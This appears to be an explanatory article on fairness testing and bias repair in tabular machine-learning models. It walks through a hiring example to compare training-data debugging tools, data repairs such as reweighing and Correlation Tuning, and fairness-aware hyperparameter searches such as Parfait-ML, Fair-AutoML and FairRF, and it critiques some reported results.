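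Rabbi and colleagues had more success with a separate checking agent. Before any code is written, the agent reads the task and lists the attributes the decision needs. It treats all other attributes as forbidden, then checks the generated code and has violations rewritten. This cut bias by 65% compared with a single coding agent, and correctness rose from 76% to 84%. However, their correctness score is higher when code leaves out protected attributes, so part of that gain counts the reduction in bias a second time.

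### What flip tests can miss

Many of the people in these tests could not exist. A tool that picks each column's value independently can produce a 19-year-old with a doctorate and 30 years' experience. A model's decision about such a person may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. Testing only real records avoids this problem, but Galhotra and colleagues point out that it can hide discrimination. The number of unfair cases found also depends heavily on the search method. Given an hour each on the same Adult network, Themis found 7,173 cases, ExpGA found 26,647 and LIMI found 38,049. These counts do not measure how many real people the network would treat unfairly.

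Some features depend on the protected attribute, and changing them along with it can reveal unfair decisions that flipping the attribute alone misses, as the hiring simulation showed. (In their survey of fairness testing, Chen and colleagues call the requirement behind flipping the attribute alone causal fairness, and the one behind changing the dependent features too counterfactual fairness.) But testers of real models seldom know exactly what to change. For the neural networks, Akash and colleagues used simple rules about linked features such as sex and marital role, and they accept that some of the resulting test pairs may be invalid.

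Finally, removing every flip can leave a large gap between groups. Suppose the employer uses Remi's rule to relabel graduates and hires all 400 of them. No decision now depends on sex, and 100 women get jobs that the deeper tree would have denied them. But these are the same decisions the shallow tree makes, with the same 25-point gap.

Galhotra and colleagues proved that when all possible inputs count equally, the gap between groups cannot be larger than the flip rate. A program with no flips therefore has no gap on these inputs, where men and women are equally likely to have a degree. But among the employer's applicants, half of the men and only a quarter of the women have a degree, so a program with no flips can still have a gap.

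## Debugging the training data

Remi's rules describe which people get unfair decisions, but not why. The cause often lies in the training records. Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018), in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*, treated mislabelled training records as bugs and proposed a way to find them. An expert verifies the correct labels of a few cases. An algorithm then looks for the smallest set of changes to the training labels that would make a retrained model decide those cases correctly, and the expert checks the labels it flags. In their toy example, a Ministry of Magic has turned down well-educated applicants from non-magical families, and two verified cases are enough to flag likely errors in its hiring records.

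The employer may not know which past applicants deserved a job. Other tools therefore start from the gap between groups and search for the training records that cause it.

### Tracing a gap to groups of records

Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, presented Gopher, a tool that looks for groups of training records whose removal would shrink the gap. Each group must fit a short description, such as "women under 45", so that a person can inspect it. Gopher gives each group a responsibility score:

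responsibility = (gap before removal − gap after removal and retraining) / gap before removal

A score of 1 means that the gap disappears, and a negative score means that it grows. Gopher ranks the groups by their score divided by their share of the records, so a small group ranks above a large one with the same score.

The employer's deeper tree hires every male graduate and no woman, a gap of 50 points. If the employer removes the 300 male graduates, the only graduates left are women, most of them labelled "not hire". The retrained tree hires nobody, so the gap falls to zero and the removed group has a responsibility of 1. Dividing that by the group's 30% share of the records gives a ranking score of 3.3. If the employer instead removes the 100 female graduates, the retrained tree no longer separates graduates by sex and hires them all, which reduces the gap to 25 points. This group's responsibility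 is only 0.5, but it makes up just 10% of the records, so its score is 5 and it ranks first.

This ranking can help people choose which records to check. Of the 100 female graduates, 55 are labelled "not hire", and someone could review whether they deserved that label. But deleting women's records is a questionable way to reduce bias against women, and the score doesn't show whether the labels are wrong.

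Retraining a model for every possible group would take too long, so Gopher estimates the result. Training ends at the parameter values θ that minimise the model's total error on the records, which researchers call its loss. Removing one record z out of n moves that minimum by roughly

Δθ ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) measures how the error on that one record changes as the parameters change, and H measures how sharply the total error curves around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less one record can move the minimum. Gopher then estimates the change in the gap by multiplying Δθ by the gap's sensitivity to the parameters. Adding up these effects works poorly for large groups of similar records, so Gopher corrects for how the records in a group interact. In tests on the German dataset, computing the estimates was up to 10,000 times faster than retraining for groups of at most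 10% of the records.

Gopher begins its search with groups defined by a single condition, such as "women" or "aged 45 or over". It discards groups below a minimum size, usually 5% of the records, and combines the others in pairs. It keeps a combination only if its estimated responsibility is higher than that of both its parts. It also skips any group that largely overlaps with a higher-ranked one.

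On the German dataset, the model favoured people aged 45 and over. Gopher's top group was women of that age, who made up 5% of the records. Pradhan and colleagues found that removing them cut the model's SPD by 55.2%. The records Gopher picked out were mainly of older people labelled as good credit risks, so without them the model relied less on age. Gopher did worse with neural networks, greatly underestimating the effect of removing a group. Removing its top group on the Adult dataset cut the gap by only 12%.

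Adult also has a flaw that rebalancing would not correct. It lists household income for married people, and it includes more married men than married women. Removing all married people would eliminate almost all the bias, but they make up about 47% of the records, so Gopher ranks that group too low to report it.

Gopher's estimate works only for models whose error changes smoothly with their parameters, which rules out decision trees. Surve and Pradhan (2024) built FairDebugger for random forests, which are collections of decision trees that vote. They describe it in *Example-Based Explanations for Random Forests Using Machine Unlearning*. FairDebugger uses machine unlearning, which updates a trained model as if certain records had never been in its training data. Its forest stores counts at every question in every tree. When FairDebugger removes a group, it updates the counts and rebuilds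 only the branches where a different question would now work better. The questions near the top of each tree are chosen at random, so they rarely need replacing. FairDebugger then measures the new gap and moves on to the next group, combining and discarding groups much as Gopher does.

The top group for statistical parity difference (SPD) on the Adult dataset was men with a bachelor's degree, who made up 11.67% of the records. Removing them cut the disparity by 51.89% and slightly improved accuracy. Different fairness measures produced different lists of groups, so there was no single set of bad records.

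Some results are hard to interpret. *Explaining Fairness Violations using Machine Unlearning* (Surve and Pradhan, 2025) tests a later version, renamed FUME, on more datasets. One contains police stops in New York, and the model predicts who will be frisked. Removing all the women, 6.5% of the records, eliminated the gap between races. Surve and Pradhan attribute this to a correlation between sex and race, but that correlation is not evidence that anything was wrong with the women's records.

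On the German dataset, each of the top five groups held 5% to 12% of the records and accounted for about 90% to 98% of the gap. But the dataset has only 1,000 records, so a few changed decisions in the test set can close the gap. Because FUME evaluated more than 2,000 groups on so little data, some may have ranked highest by chance. On a dataset of about 140,000 Californians, the top group held 15% of the records and accounted for 27% of the gap. That search took almost two and a half hours.

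Surve and Pradhan also tried the cruder repair of deleting everyone in the unprivileged group who had an unfavourable label. On the Adult dataset, this removed 40% of the data and cut the gap by 74%, but accuracy fell by nearly 15%. On the police data, it reversed the gap and made it eight times as large. The tools are more useful for choosing which records to inspect than which to delete. *FairLint-DL* (2026) puts this kind of inspection in the developer's code editor, where right-clicking a dataset starts a set of fairness checks before the full model exists.

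### Changing how much each record counts

Four families of repair change the training data without waiting for anyone to inspect it. The simplest is reweighing, which Kamiran and Calders described in 2011. It keeps every record but changes how much each one counts in training. The weight depends on the person's sex and label:

weight = (people of that sex × people with that label) / (all people × people with both)

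For men labelled "hire", the weight is (600 × 320) / (1,000 × 240) = 0.8. If sex and label were unrelated, there would be 192 such men, but the records contain 240, so each one counts for less.

| Records | Actual number | Number if sex and label were unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, "hire" | 240 | 192 | 0.80 |
| Men, "not hire" | 360 | 408 | 1.13 |
| Women, "hire" | 80 | 128 | 1.60 |
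| Women, "not hire" | 320 | 272 | 0.85 |

During training, the algorithm multiplies the error on each record by that record's weight. The weighted share of people with the label "hire" is now 32% for both men and women.

Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal rates in the decisions. Half the men but only a quarter of the women have degrees, so the overall weighted rates can match only if women have higher rates than men with the same education. After reweighing, the label "hire" carries 61% of the weight among female graduates and 46% among male graduates. The deeper tree therefore hires every female graduate and no men. This turns a 50-point gap in favour of men into a 25-point gap in favour of women and lowers accuracy from 71% to 67%, which is worse than rejecting everybody. The shallow tree cannot distinguish men from women, so it still hires all graduates and keeps its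 25-point gap.

A tree this small exaggerates the effect, because each branch predicts the same hiring decision for everyone in it. The predictions of a model with more columns would shift less abruptly, but the problem would remain, since reweighing removes the link between sex and label but not the one between sex and degrees.

### Removing suspect records and inventing new ones

Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues (2020) objected in *Fairway* that earlier repairs relied on the original labels, which biased people or programs may have assigned. Fairway splits the training records by the protected attribute and trains a separate model on each part. Both models then predict a label for every record. If the two predictions for a person differ, that person's outcome seems to depend on their group, so Fairway drops the record. It trains the final model on the remaining records, with settings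 chosen for both fairness and accuracy.

If the degree column were the only input, the employer's model for men would predict "hire" for graduates and its model for women would predict "hire" for nobody, so the two would disagree about all 400 graduates. Dropping those records leaves 600 people without degrees, 18% of them labelled "hire", and a model trained on them rejects everyone. This reduces the gap between men and women to zero, but it also removes the records needed to identify promising applicants. The two models would disagree less often if the data had more columns.

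Chakraborty and colleagues introduced Fair-SMOTE in their 2021 paper on the root causes of bias. It also drops suspect records, which it finds by situation testing, a flip test on the training data. The share of records that failed the test ranged from 3% on Adult, with race as the protected attribute, to 19% on Bank, with age.

Fair-SMOTE's other step adds synthetic records to the training data. It is named after SMOTE, an older technique for data in which one label is rare. SMOTE picks a real record with the rare label, finds a similar one, and creates a new record between the two. SMOTE can make unfairness worse. In Adult, 86% of the people with high incomes are men, so most of the high-income records it adds describe men. With logistic regression, SMOTE raised SPD on Adult from 0.21 to 0.33 and EOD from 0.24 to 0.37. Chakraborty and colleagues tested three other ways of balancing the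 labels and concluded that all of them damaged fairness. With all three, SPD and EOD rose but AOD fell.

Fair-SMOTE balances the protected attribute and the label together. The employer's four subgroups have 240, 360, 80 and 320 people, so raising each to 360 requires 440 synthetic records: 120 men labelled "hire", 280 women labelled "hire" and 40 women labelled "not hire". To create a woman labelled "hire", the method might start with a real woman aged 30 with four years' experience and a similar one aged 34 with eight. A synthetic woman halfway between them would be 32 with six years' experience. Fair-SMOTE moves every column by the same proportion to preserve relationships such as the one between age and experience.

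If the invented people have degrees as often as the real people they resemble, most graduates of both sexes in the balanced data are labelled "hire". The deeper tree would then hire every graduate, which would cut its gap from 50 points to 25. The remaining 25 points come from the difference in degrees, which balancing the labels does not change.

Chakraborty and colleagues reported that Fair-SMOTE reduced bias about as well as earlier methods, with higher recall (the true positive rate) and a higher F1 score. However, the invented records contain little new information. Of the employer's 360 women labelled "hire", 280 would be blends of the other 80. If the managers hired only women who had attended certain universities, the invented women would come from those universities too. MAAT avoids inventing records by discarding some from the larger subgroups, but this leaves less data.

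### Subtracting the protected attribute from the features

In *Training data debugging for the fairness of machine learning software*, Li and colleagues (2022) argued that biased features are the root cause of unfairness, and that deleting a whole feature also discards useful information. Their method, linear-regression-based training data debugging (LTDD), tries to remove only the part of each feature that depends on the protected attribute.

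Suppose the employer's male applicants have an average of 10 years' experience and the women an average of 6. LTDD fits a straight line that predicts experience from sex, with A equal to 1 for men and 0 for women:

predicted experience = 6 + 4 × A

It then tests whether the slope, here 4, is larger than chance would be likely to produce. If not, it leaves the column as it is. Otherwise it subtracts the prediction from each person's value. A man with 12 years' experience gets 12 − 10 = 2, and a woman with 8 years gets 8 − 6 = 2, so the model treats them as equally experienced. The employer must subtract the same predictions from new applicants' values, so it needs to know each applicant's sex.

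A straight-line correction can equalise the averages of the two groups but not remove other differences. If men's experience varies more than women's, the highest corrected values will still belong mostly to men.

Columns with only two values are harder to repair. In the employer's records, the predicted value of "has a degree" (1 for yes, 0 for no) is 0.5 for men and 0.25 for women. Subtracting these predictions leaves men with 0.5 or −0.5 and women with 0.75 or −0.25. Both groups now average zero, but each of the four numbers reveals both a person's sex and whether they have a degree. A tree with two questions can pick out the graduates, whose values are all above zero, and then separate the men at 0.5 from the women at 0.75. It would hire every male graduate and no woman, as before, even if the employer had deleted the sex column. A model that only adds up weighted columns could not separate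 the groups in this way.

Li and colleagues tested LTDD on nine datasets with three kinds of classifier and found that it improved fairness more than four other methods did, with less or comparable damage to performance. However, *FAIREDU* (2024), which uses regression on several protected attributes, beat LTDD in 35 of 60 fairness comparisons and lost the other 25. This modest advantage suggests that subtracting one attribute's effect at a time is not clearly the best approach.

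### Changing the recorded sex

Xiao and colleagues, in *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, identify the defect as the correlation between the protected attribute and the label. Their method, Correlation Tuning, changes only the protected attribute in some records. In hiring data, for example, it records randomly chosen men labelled "hire" as women until sex and label are no longer correlated.

The phi coefficient measures this correlation on a scale from −1 to 1. With a men labelled "hire", b men labelled "not hire", c women labelled "hire" and d women labelled "not hire", it is

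φ = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For the employer this gives (240 × 320 − 360 × 80) / √(600 × 400 × 320 × 680), or 0.21. Phi is zero when the top of the fraction is zero. Recording k of the men as women lowers a by k and raises c by k, so the employer needs

(240 − k) × 320 = 360 × (80 + k)

The solution is k = 48,000 / 680, or about 71 of the 240 men. The altered records contain 169 "hire" labels among 529 men and 151 among 471 women, a rate of 32% for each group.

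These are the same rates that reweighing produced, and the deeper tree changes in the same way. About 49 of the 71 relabelled men would have degrees. Relabelling them leaves "hire" as the minority label among male graduates (46%) and makes it the majority label among recorded female graduates (63%), so the tree hires only women. The method edits only the sex column, so a model that does not use that column would not change.

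The second version of Correlation Tuning deals with proxies by searching for a better number of records to change, which may be higher or lower than the one that makes phi zero. It tries to minimise

(1 − F1) + (1 − accuracy) + SPD + AOD + EOD

The search method is particle swarm optimisation, in which a set of candidate values moves towards the best ones found so far. For the employer, the best number is well below 71. Relabelling about 30 men makes "hire" the majority label among graduates of both sexes, so the deeper tree hires all the graduates. The sum above is then 1.26, compared with 2.48 for the original tree and 2.30 after 71 changes, but the 25-point gap that comes from degrees remains.

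Xiao and colleagues tested both versions on ten tasks, from five datasets with two protected attributes each, using six kinds of model. On average, the second version cut SPD by 46.9%, AOD by 58.1% and EOD by 51.0%, and it was above the trade-off baseline in 79.9% of cases. The simpler first version did almost as well, cutting the three measures by 57.4%, 54.6% and 40.6%, and was above the baseline in 79.2% of cases. The first version's results help to answer the objection that the second version optimises the same fairness measures that the researchers use to score it.

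The gains also went to the group that needed them. With logistic regression on Adult, the second version raised women's true positive rate from 0.18 to 0.36, while overall accuracy fell by only one percentage point. Xiao and colleagues kept the original test records, so these rates were measured on real women's data.

In the training data, however, 71 of the employer's 151 successful "women" would be men. If women's careers differ from men's, for example because of parental leave, the model would learn about women partly from men's careers. Xiao and colleagues advise using the altered data only for training. A firm that later used the file to report how many women it had hired would get the wrong number.

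### What each repair changes and what it costs

| Repair | What it treats as faulty | What it does to the employer's records | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | The mix of groups and labels | Gives each record a weight from 0.80 to 1.60 | A few women's records count for much more |
| Fairway | Records with suspect labels | Drops records on which two models disagree | Lost data |
| Fair-SMOTE | Suspect labels and unequal subgroups | Drops some records and adds up to 440 or more | Lost data and invented people |
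| LTDD | Features that depend on sex | Subtracts the part that sex predicts | Assumes a linear relationship |
| Correlation Tuning | The correlation between sex and label | Records up to about 71 men as women | False attributes |

Xiao and colleagues also tested Fair-SMOTE and LTDD. In the table below, the first column of figures shows the share of tests in which the repair reduced bias. The last column shows how repairing bias on one attribute affected bias on another, such as the effect on racial bias when the repair targeted sex.

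| Repair | Tests with less bias | Change in AOD | Change in EOD | Change in AOD for the other attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | 63.3% | −12.9% | −29.3% | +92.7% |
| LTDD | 61.1% | −9.8% | −3.1% | −0.2% |
| Correlation Tuning, first version | 92.2% | −54.6% | −40.6% | +0.1% |
| Correlation Tuning, second version | 97.8% | −58.1% | −51.0% | +0.3% |

Fair-SMOTE nearly doubled the AOD for the attribute it was not targeting. It adds synthetic records with values in every column, including race, so balancing the data by sex can make the mix of races and labels less equal. Correlation Tuning edits one column and had almost no side effects. LTDD had equally small side effects and looks better on SPD, which it cut by 29.2%, but it beat the trade-off baseline in only 61.9% of cases.

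The repairs also differ in speed. Twenty runs of logistic regression on Adult took 4 seconds without a repair, and no more than that with LTDD or the first version of Correlation Tuning. The second version took 22 seconds, and Fair-SMOTE took 196. The researchers were comparing their own method, Correlation Tuning, with its rivals on tabular data with two groups per attribute, so the results may favor it.

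None of these repairs identifies which of the three possible histories produced the employer's records. Correcting wrongful rejections of women would give both sexes a rate of 40%. Restoring the discarded files of rejected men, or counting each remaining rejected man 2.67 times, would give both a rate of 20%. Reweighing and the first version of Correlation Tuning produce 32% in either case. If the applicants did differ in qualifications, both methods would hide that difference.

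Testing cannot show which history is true, because the test labels come from the same managers. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) warn that engineers usually split their data into training and test records at random, so bias in one is likely to be in the other, and the reported fairness may be misleading. A model that reproduced every one of the employer's labels would have an EOD and AOD of zero, even if 80 of those labels were wrongful rejections of women. A repaired model that also hired those 80 women would still have an EOD of zero, but its AOD would rise to 0.125 and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 92%.

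## Choosing a model's settings to reduce bias

An engineer can also reduce bias by changing the model's hyperparameters, without altering the training data. For example, lowering the maximum depth of the employer's tree from two to one cut the gap from 50 points to 25 and lowered accuracy by one point. Other changes can reduce bias without lowering accuracy, because accuracy depends only on how many mistakes a model makes, not on whom they affect. Suppose the employer retrains its 81.6% accurate model with new settings, and the new version hires 24 more women, 12 of them qualified. The 12 correct hires offset the 12 mistaken ones, so accuracy does not change, and an engineer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either version. But SPD falls from 0.24 to 0.18, and EOD from 0.20 to 0.05.

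In *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained thousands of models on the Adult dataset, each with different hyperparameters. Fairness varied widely at every level of accuracy. One model was 44.8% fairer than the most accurate one and 0.8% less accurate, but selecting for accuracy alone would have missed it.

### Finding the settings responsible

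Tizpaz-Niari, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries*, presented Parfait-ML, a tool that looks for settings that make a model unusually fair or unusually biased. It starts from the default configuration (a complete set of hyperparameter values) and can search in three ways:

- Random search draws every value at random.
- Black-box search picks a configuration it has already kept, favouring recent ones, and changes one value.
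- Gray-box search does the same, but also keeps configurations that make the library run code in a way no earlier configuration did.

Parfait-ML rules out configurations more than one percentage point less accurate than the default. It then groups the remaining configurations by accuracy and bias into two or three clusters, and trains a small decision tree to predict a configuration's cluster from its settings. The tree's splits show which settings separate fair models from biased ones.

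Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested five learning algorithms from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, on six tasks. For a random forest trained on Adult, with sex as the protected attribute, four-hour searches found an average of 603 valid configurations, with accuracies between 83% and 85.7%. Their AOD ranged from 5.8% to 19.0% and their EOD from 4.8% to 32.3%. Some of that spread reflects differences in accuracy, but EOD still ranged from 7.5% to 23.0% among configurations within one percentage point of the best accuracy.

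The default forest was already near the fair end of the range, with an EOD of 5.4%, and a six-minute search for fairer settings lowered it only to 5.0%. So the range on this task is wide mostly because bad settings can make the forest much less fair. The search helped more on the German dataset, where it cut the forest's EOD from 11.6% to 0.1% and raised accuracy from 74.0% to 78.1%. Parfait-ML reduced EOD in 23 of 24 combinations of algorithm and task, and significantly lowered accuracy in one. It also beat Fairway's tuning step in six comparisons and lost in two.

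Gray-box search found no more extreme configurations than black-box search did. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues suggest that tracking the code doesn't help because the bias comes from poorly chosen settings, not from programming mistakes. Random search did about as well as the other two except on decision trees, where it found only 158 valid configurations on Adult, against 7,351 for black-box search.

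### Maximum features and leaf size

Of the 180 explanatory trees for random forests, 170 included the maximum features setting, which limits how many columns a forest may consider at each question. Minimum leaf size, the smallest share of records that may end up in one branch, appeared in 160.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues associate more bias with limiting the columns available for each question to the square root or base-2 logarithm of the total, which is three or four of Adult's 14. To see how this can happen, suppose the employer trains many one-question trees on degree and sex, and averages their estimates of how likely each applicant is to have the label "hire". If both columns are available to every tree, all the trees use degree, and every graduate scores 52.5%. If only one column, chosen at random, is available to each tree, about half the trees have to use sex. Male graduates then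 score about 46% and female graduates about 36%.

Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Jie Zhang and Mark Harman, which reported that restricting the number of features strengthens bias. Removing a feature from the data differs from hiding it at some of a random forest's splits, because the forest can still use it at others. Both findings link restricting features to more bias, but they don't prove a common cause.

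There is also a problem with how Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues interpret "auto". They write that "None" and "auto" let the forest consider every column, while "sqrt" and "log2" restrict it. According to scikit-learn's documentation, however, "auto" means the square root in a forest classifier. An older version of the text on OpenML, a site for sharing datasets and experiments, describes "sqrt" as the "same as" "auto". For a classifier, their explanation therefore treats two names for the same setting as if they had different effects.

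The confusion may come from scikit-learn's forest regressor, which predicts numbers instead of classes. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues cite its documentation. Lightrun's *Reconsider default of `max_features` of RandomForestRegressor*, a repost of a scikit-learn discussion, confirms that "auto" changed to the square root for the classifier but not for the regressor. The error does not affect the measured ranges of bias, but it weakens the explanation for them.

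Leaf size can affect bias because a leaf predicts the more common label among its records. Suppose 40 women in the employer's records have a professional certificate, and 30 of them are labelled "hire". If every leaf must hold at least 50 records, the tree has to group these women with other people and may reject them all. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues give a similar explanation for the bias they saw in forests with a minimum leaf size.

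Setting a minimum number of records can also reduce the gap. The employer's deeper tree separates 100 female graduates from 300 male ones. A minimum of 150 records would block that split, so the tree would hire all the graduates and its gap would fall from 50 points to 25.

### Tuning for fairness as well as accuracy

Many firms already tune their models for accuracy, and Cruz and colleagues wanted to add fairness at no extra training cost. Their method, Fairband, builds on Hyperband, which tries many configurations cheaply and spends more only on the promising ones. In one schedule, it trains 81 configurations on about 1% of the data, the best 27 on about 4%, the best 9 on 11%, the best 3 on 33% and the winner on everything. Fairband ranks them by

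score = α × accuracy + (1 − α) × fairness

where both measures run from 0 to 1. The user can fix α or let Fairband update it:

α = 0.5 × (average fairness − average accuracy) + 0.5

If the models so far average 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for fairness, α becomes 0.3, and the search gives more weight to fairness. The method assumes that a configuration that does well on a small sample will also do well on the full data. This is risky for small groups. A one per cent sample of the employer's records has 10 people, who would include on average fewer than one woman labelled "hire".

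Nguyen, Biswas and Rajan (2023), in *Fix Fairness, Don't Ruin Accuracy*, built Fair-AutoML on Auto-Sklearn, a tool that uses the results of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. Fair-AutoML looks for the configuration with the lowest cost:

cost = β × bias + (1 − β) × (1 − accuracy)

The starting value of β depends on the biased model's accuracy a, its bias f, and the accuracy a₀ of always predicting the majority class:

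β = (a − a₀) / (a − a₀ + f)

For the employer's 81.6% accurate model, with SPD as the measure of bias, β is 0.136 / (0.136 + 0.24), or 0.36. At this weight, the original model, the rule that rejects everybody, and every point on the straight line between them have a cost of 0.204. That line is Fairea's trade-off baseline, so the models with a lower cost are the ones above it. The "good" repair described earlier, with an SPD of 0.12 and an accuracy of 80.8%, has a cost of 0.166.

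Each time Fair-AutoML finds a model with a lower penalty than the majority-class rule, it raises β, the weight on bias in that penalty, by 0.05. After a set number of failed attempts, it returns β to its previous value and keeps it there for the rest of the search.

Fair-AutoML also prunes the search space to save time. Nguyen and colleagues collected 231 datasets that record age, sex or race and ran ten one-hour searches for each combination of dataset, protected attribute and type of model. They stored the range of settings used by the best models, leaving out extreme values. For a new task, Fair-AutoML finds the stored dataset with the most similar numbers of rows and columns, and searches only within that dataset's range. This is a crude way to match datasets, since a difference of 100 rows counts for more than a difference of 50 columns, and neither number is a good guide to bias. Nguyen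 and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may do poorly if no stored dataset is similar enough.

Fair-AutoML was tested on 16 models from the data-science site Kaggle, with four measures of bias for each. It repaired 60 of these 64 cases, while Parfait-ML repaired 36 and Auto-Sklearn without the fairness additions repaired 28. The best of the other repair methods repaired 44. A repair counted as successful if it beat Fairea's baseline, which favours Fair-AutoML because its cost function starts from that baseline. With decision trees on the Adult dataset, Parfait-ML reached a lower EOD (0.2% against 3.6%), but Fair-AutoML was more accurate (84.7% against 81.7%).

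### FairRF: evolving settings and flipped records

Fairband and Fair-AutoML combine accuracy and fairness into one number. FairRF, which d'Aloisio, Hort and colleagues (2026) describe in *FairRF*, keeps them separate and gives the user a Pareto front to choose from. It also changes the training data. Each candidate in its search is a list of six values:

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| Share of protected attributes to flip | 10% to 100%, in steps of 10 |
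| Number of trees | 10, 20, 50, 80, 100, 150 or 200 |
| Measure used to choose questions | Gini, entropy or log loss |
| Maximum depth | 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50 or no limit |
| Smallest group a tree may split | 2, 3 or 4 records |
| Maximum features | Square root, base-2 logarithm or all |

This makes 13,230 possible candidates. To score one, FairRF randomly picks the chosen share of training records, flips the protected attribute in them, and trains a forest with the listed settings. It then measures accuracy and SPD on separate, unaltered records.

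Flipping sex in 10% or 20% of the employer's records would typically leave the deeper tree hiring only male graduates. With 30% to 70% flipped, recorded sex carries less information and the tree hires every graduate, which halves the gap to 25 points. With 80% or more flipped, the records largely swap the sexes, so the tree hires only female graduates and the bias is reversed.

FairRF searches with NSGA-II, an algorithm loosely modelled on natural selection. NSGA-II sorts candidates into successive fronts, the first of which is the Pareto front. In the employer's case, the Pareto front contains the deeper tree, the shallow tree and the rule that rejects everybody. The rule that hires every man and no woman belongs to a later front. The algorithm fills the next generation one front at a time, starting with the first. If only part of a front fits, it takes the candidates whose scores are furthest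 from their neighbours', which keeps the population varied.

FairRF creates new candidates through crossover and mutation. Suppose one parent flips 30% of the records and has 100 trees with a maximum depth of 10, while the other flips 60% and has 50 trees with no depth limit. Cutting both lists after the first value and swapping the ends gives one child with 30% flips, 50 trees and no depth limit, and another with 60% flips, 100 trees and a maximum depth of 10. Crossover has a 60% chance of being applied. Each child then has a 20% chance of being selected for mutation, and each value in a selected child has a one-in-six chance of changing at random. The search starts with 50 candidates and runs for 25 generations.

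d'Aloisio and colleagues compared FairRF with 26 baselines in 11 scenarios, repeating each experiment 20 times. Eight scenarios had one protected attribute and three had two. The table compares FairRF with an ordinary forest whose settings they also tuned, but without flipping any records. The first number in each cell is for the ordinary forest and the second for FairRF. MEPS is the health-care dataset listed earlier as Mep.

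| Task | Accuracy | SPD | EOD | AOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 84.1% → 85.5% | 0.102 → 0.073 | 0.049 → 0.032 | 0.047 → 0.024 |
| Adult, sex | 84.1% → 85.6% | 0.191 → 0.164 | 0.080 → 0.094 | 0.085 → 0.076 |
| Bank, age | 90.2% → 90.1% | 0.196 → 0.183 | 0.126 → 0.137 | 0.112 → 0.112 |
| Compas, race | 64.9% → 67.1% | 0.150 → 0.150 | 0.095 → 0.080 | 0.127 → 0.127 |
| Compas, sex | 64.9% → 66.8% | 0.170 → 0.088 | 0.117 → 0.040 | 0.137 → 0.057 |
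| German, age | 75.4% → 75.6% | 0.128 → 0.058 | 0.063 → 0.039 | 0.089 → 0.041 |
| German, sex | 75.4% → 74.9% | 0.061 → 0.046 | 0.039 → 0.036 | 0.055 → 0.044 |
| MEPS, race | 85.9% → 85.8% | 0.094 → 0.066 | 0.091 → 0.042 | 0.066 → 0.031 |

Averaged over the eight tasks, FairRF's SPD was 24% lower than the ordinary forest's. Random search over the same kinds of candidates reduced SPD by 10%, so evolution accounts for only part of FairRF's reduction. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of flipping records from that of choosing settings with SPD in mind, because every version of FairRF did both. FairRF's reported scores are averages over all the models on its Pareto front, but a user would pick one, which might be fairer or more accurate than the average.

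Two of d'Aloisio and colleagues' comparisons between FairRF and ordinary classifiers need care. They report that FairRF improves EOD by 114.93% over logistic regression, but a gap cannot shrink by more than 100%. The figure matches the difference between the two scores divided by FairRF's score. Relative to logistic regression's score, the reduction is about 53%. They also report that FairRF lowers recall. However, every ordinary classifier in their results has identical recall and accuracy, which suggests that they averaged recall differently for those models than for FairRF. This difference may explain the apparent fall.

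Reweighing with logistic regression beat FairRF and the other repairs on statistical parity difference, and a method that adjusts a random forest's decisions after training did best on average odds difference. FairRF was more consistent across fairness measures when d'Aloisio and colleagues paired them with accuracy or the Matthews correlation coefficient. In the scenarios with two protected attributes, it beat FairHOME, an ensemble method, on every pair of measures.

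### Choosing which measure to optimise

FairRF searches for a low SPD, and on Adult (with sex) and Bank its EOD was higher than the ordinary forest's. Fair-AutoML's results also depended on the metric it optimised. The version that optimised EOD repaired 82% of the EOD cases, while the version that optimised the ratio of favourable rates repaired 57%.

Robertson, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Fairness-Aware Model Selection Framework*, argue that engineers should see such conflicts before they choose a measure. Their method, ManyFairHPO, optimises performance and four fairness measures at once. SPD, EOD and AOD are group measures. The fourth, inverse distance, is an individual measure that penalises different decisions for people with the same label. The search uses NSGA-III, a variant of NSGA-II designed for three or more goals.

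Robertson and colleagues tested ManyFairHPO on five datasets with three kinds of model. Optimising all the measures together gave trade-offs between performance and each measure that were about as good as those from optimising that measure alone. To find conflicts between fairness measures, they checked how much worse a search did on one measure when it had optimised another. The conflicts depended strongly on the data. For random forests on Adult, the individual fairness measure conflicted sharply with EOD. On Compas, optimising one measure sometimes improved a second measure more than optimising the second directly.

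Robertson and colleagues illustrate the choice with law-school admissions data and two imaginary stakeholders, a university and its diversity committee. A model chosen for low SPD accepted 13% of Black applicants, and one chosen for individual fairness accepted 8%. The first model had a smaller gap in acceptance rates (18 points against 23), but it also accepted more Black applicants who were labelled unqualified in the data. They warn that if those students struggled, their results could reinforce the prejudice that had kept others out. In the scenario, the university and the committee respond by shifting some weight from SPD to individual fairness. The argument relies on the labels, which may themselves be biased.

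### Whether good settings hold up on other data

A search that tries hundreds of configurations can find one that looks fair by luck. If the employer set aside a quarter of its records to compare configurations, that quarter would include only about 20 qualified women, so changing the decision for one of them would move EOD by about five percentage points. Some of the configurations would probably have an EOD near zero on these records but a larger one on new applicants.

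Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues used the same 25% of the data to choose configurations and to report their scores. For the German dataset, that is 250 people, so the reported drop in EOD from 11.6% to 0.1% is probably larger than it would be on new data. d'Aloisio and colleagues describe a safer design for FairRF, which uses half of the records for training, 20% for choosing candidates and 30% for the final test. But they also write that they score candidates during the search on "the testing set", which contradicts this description. If the code did so, their results are too optimistic as well.

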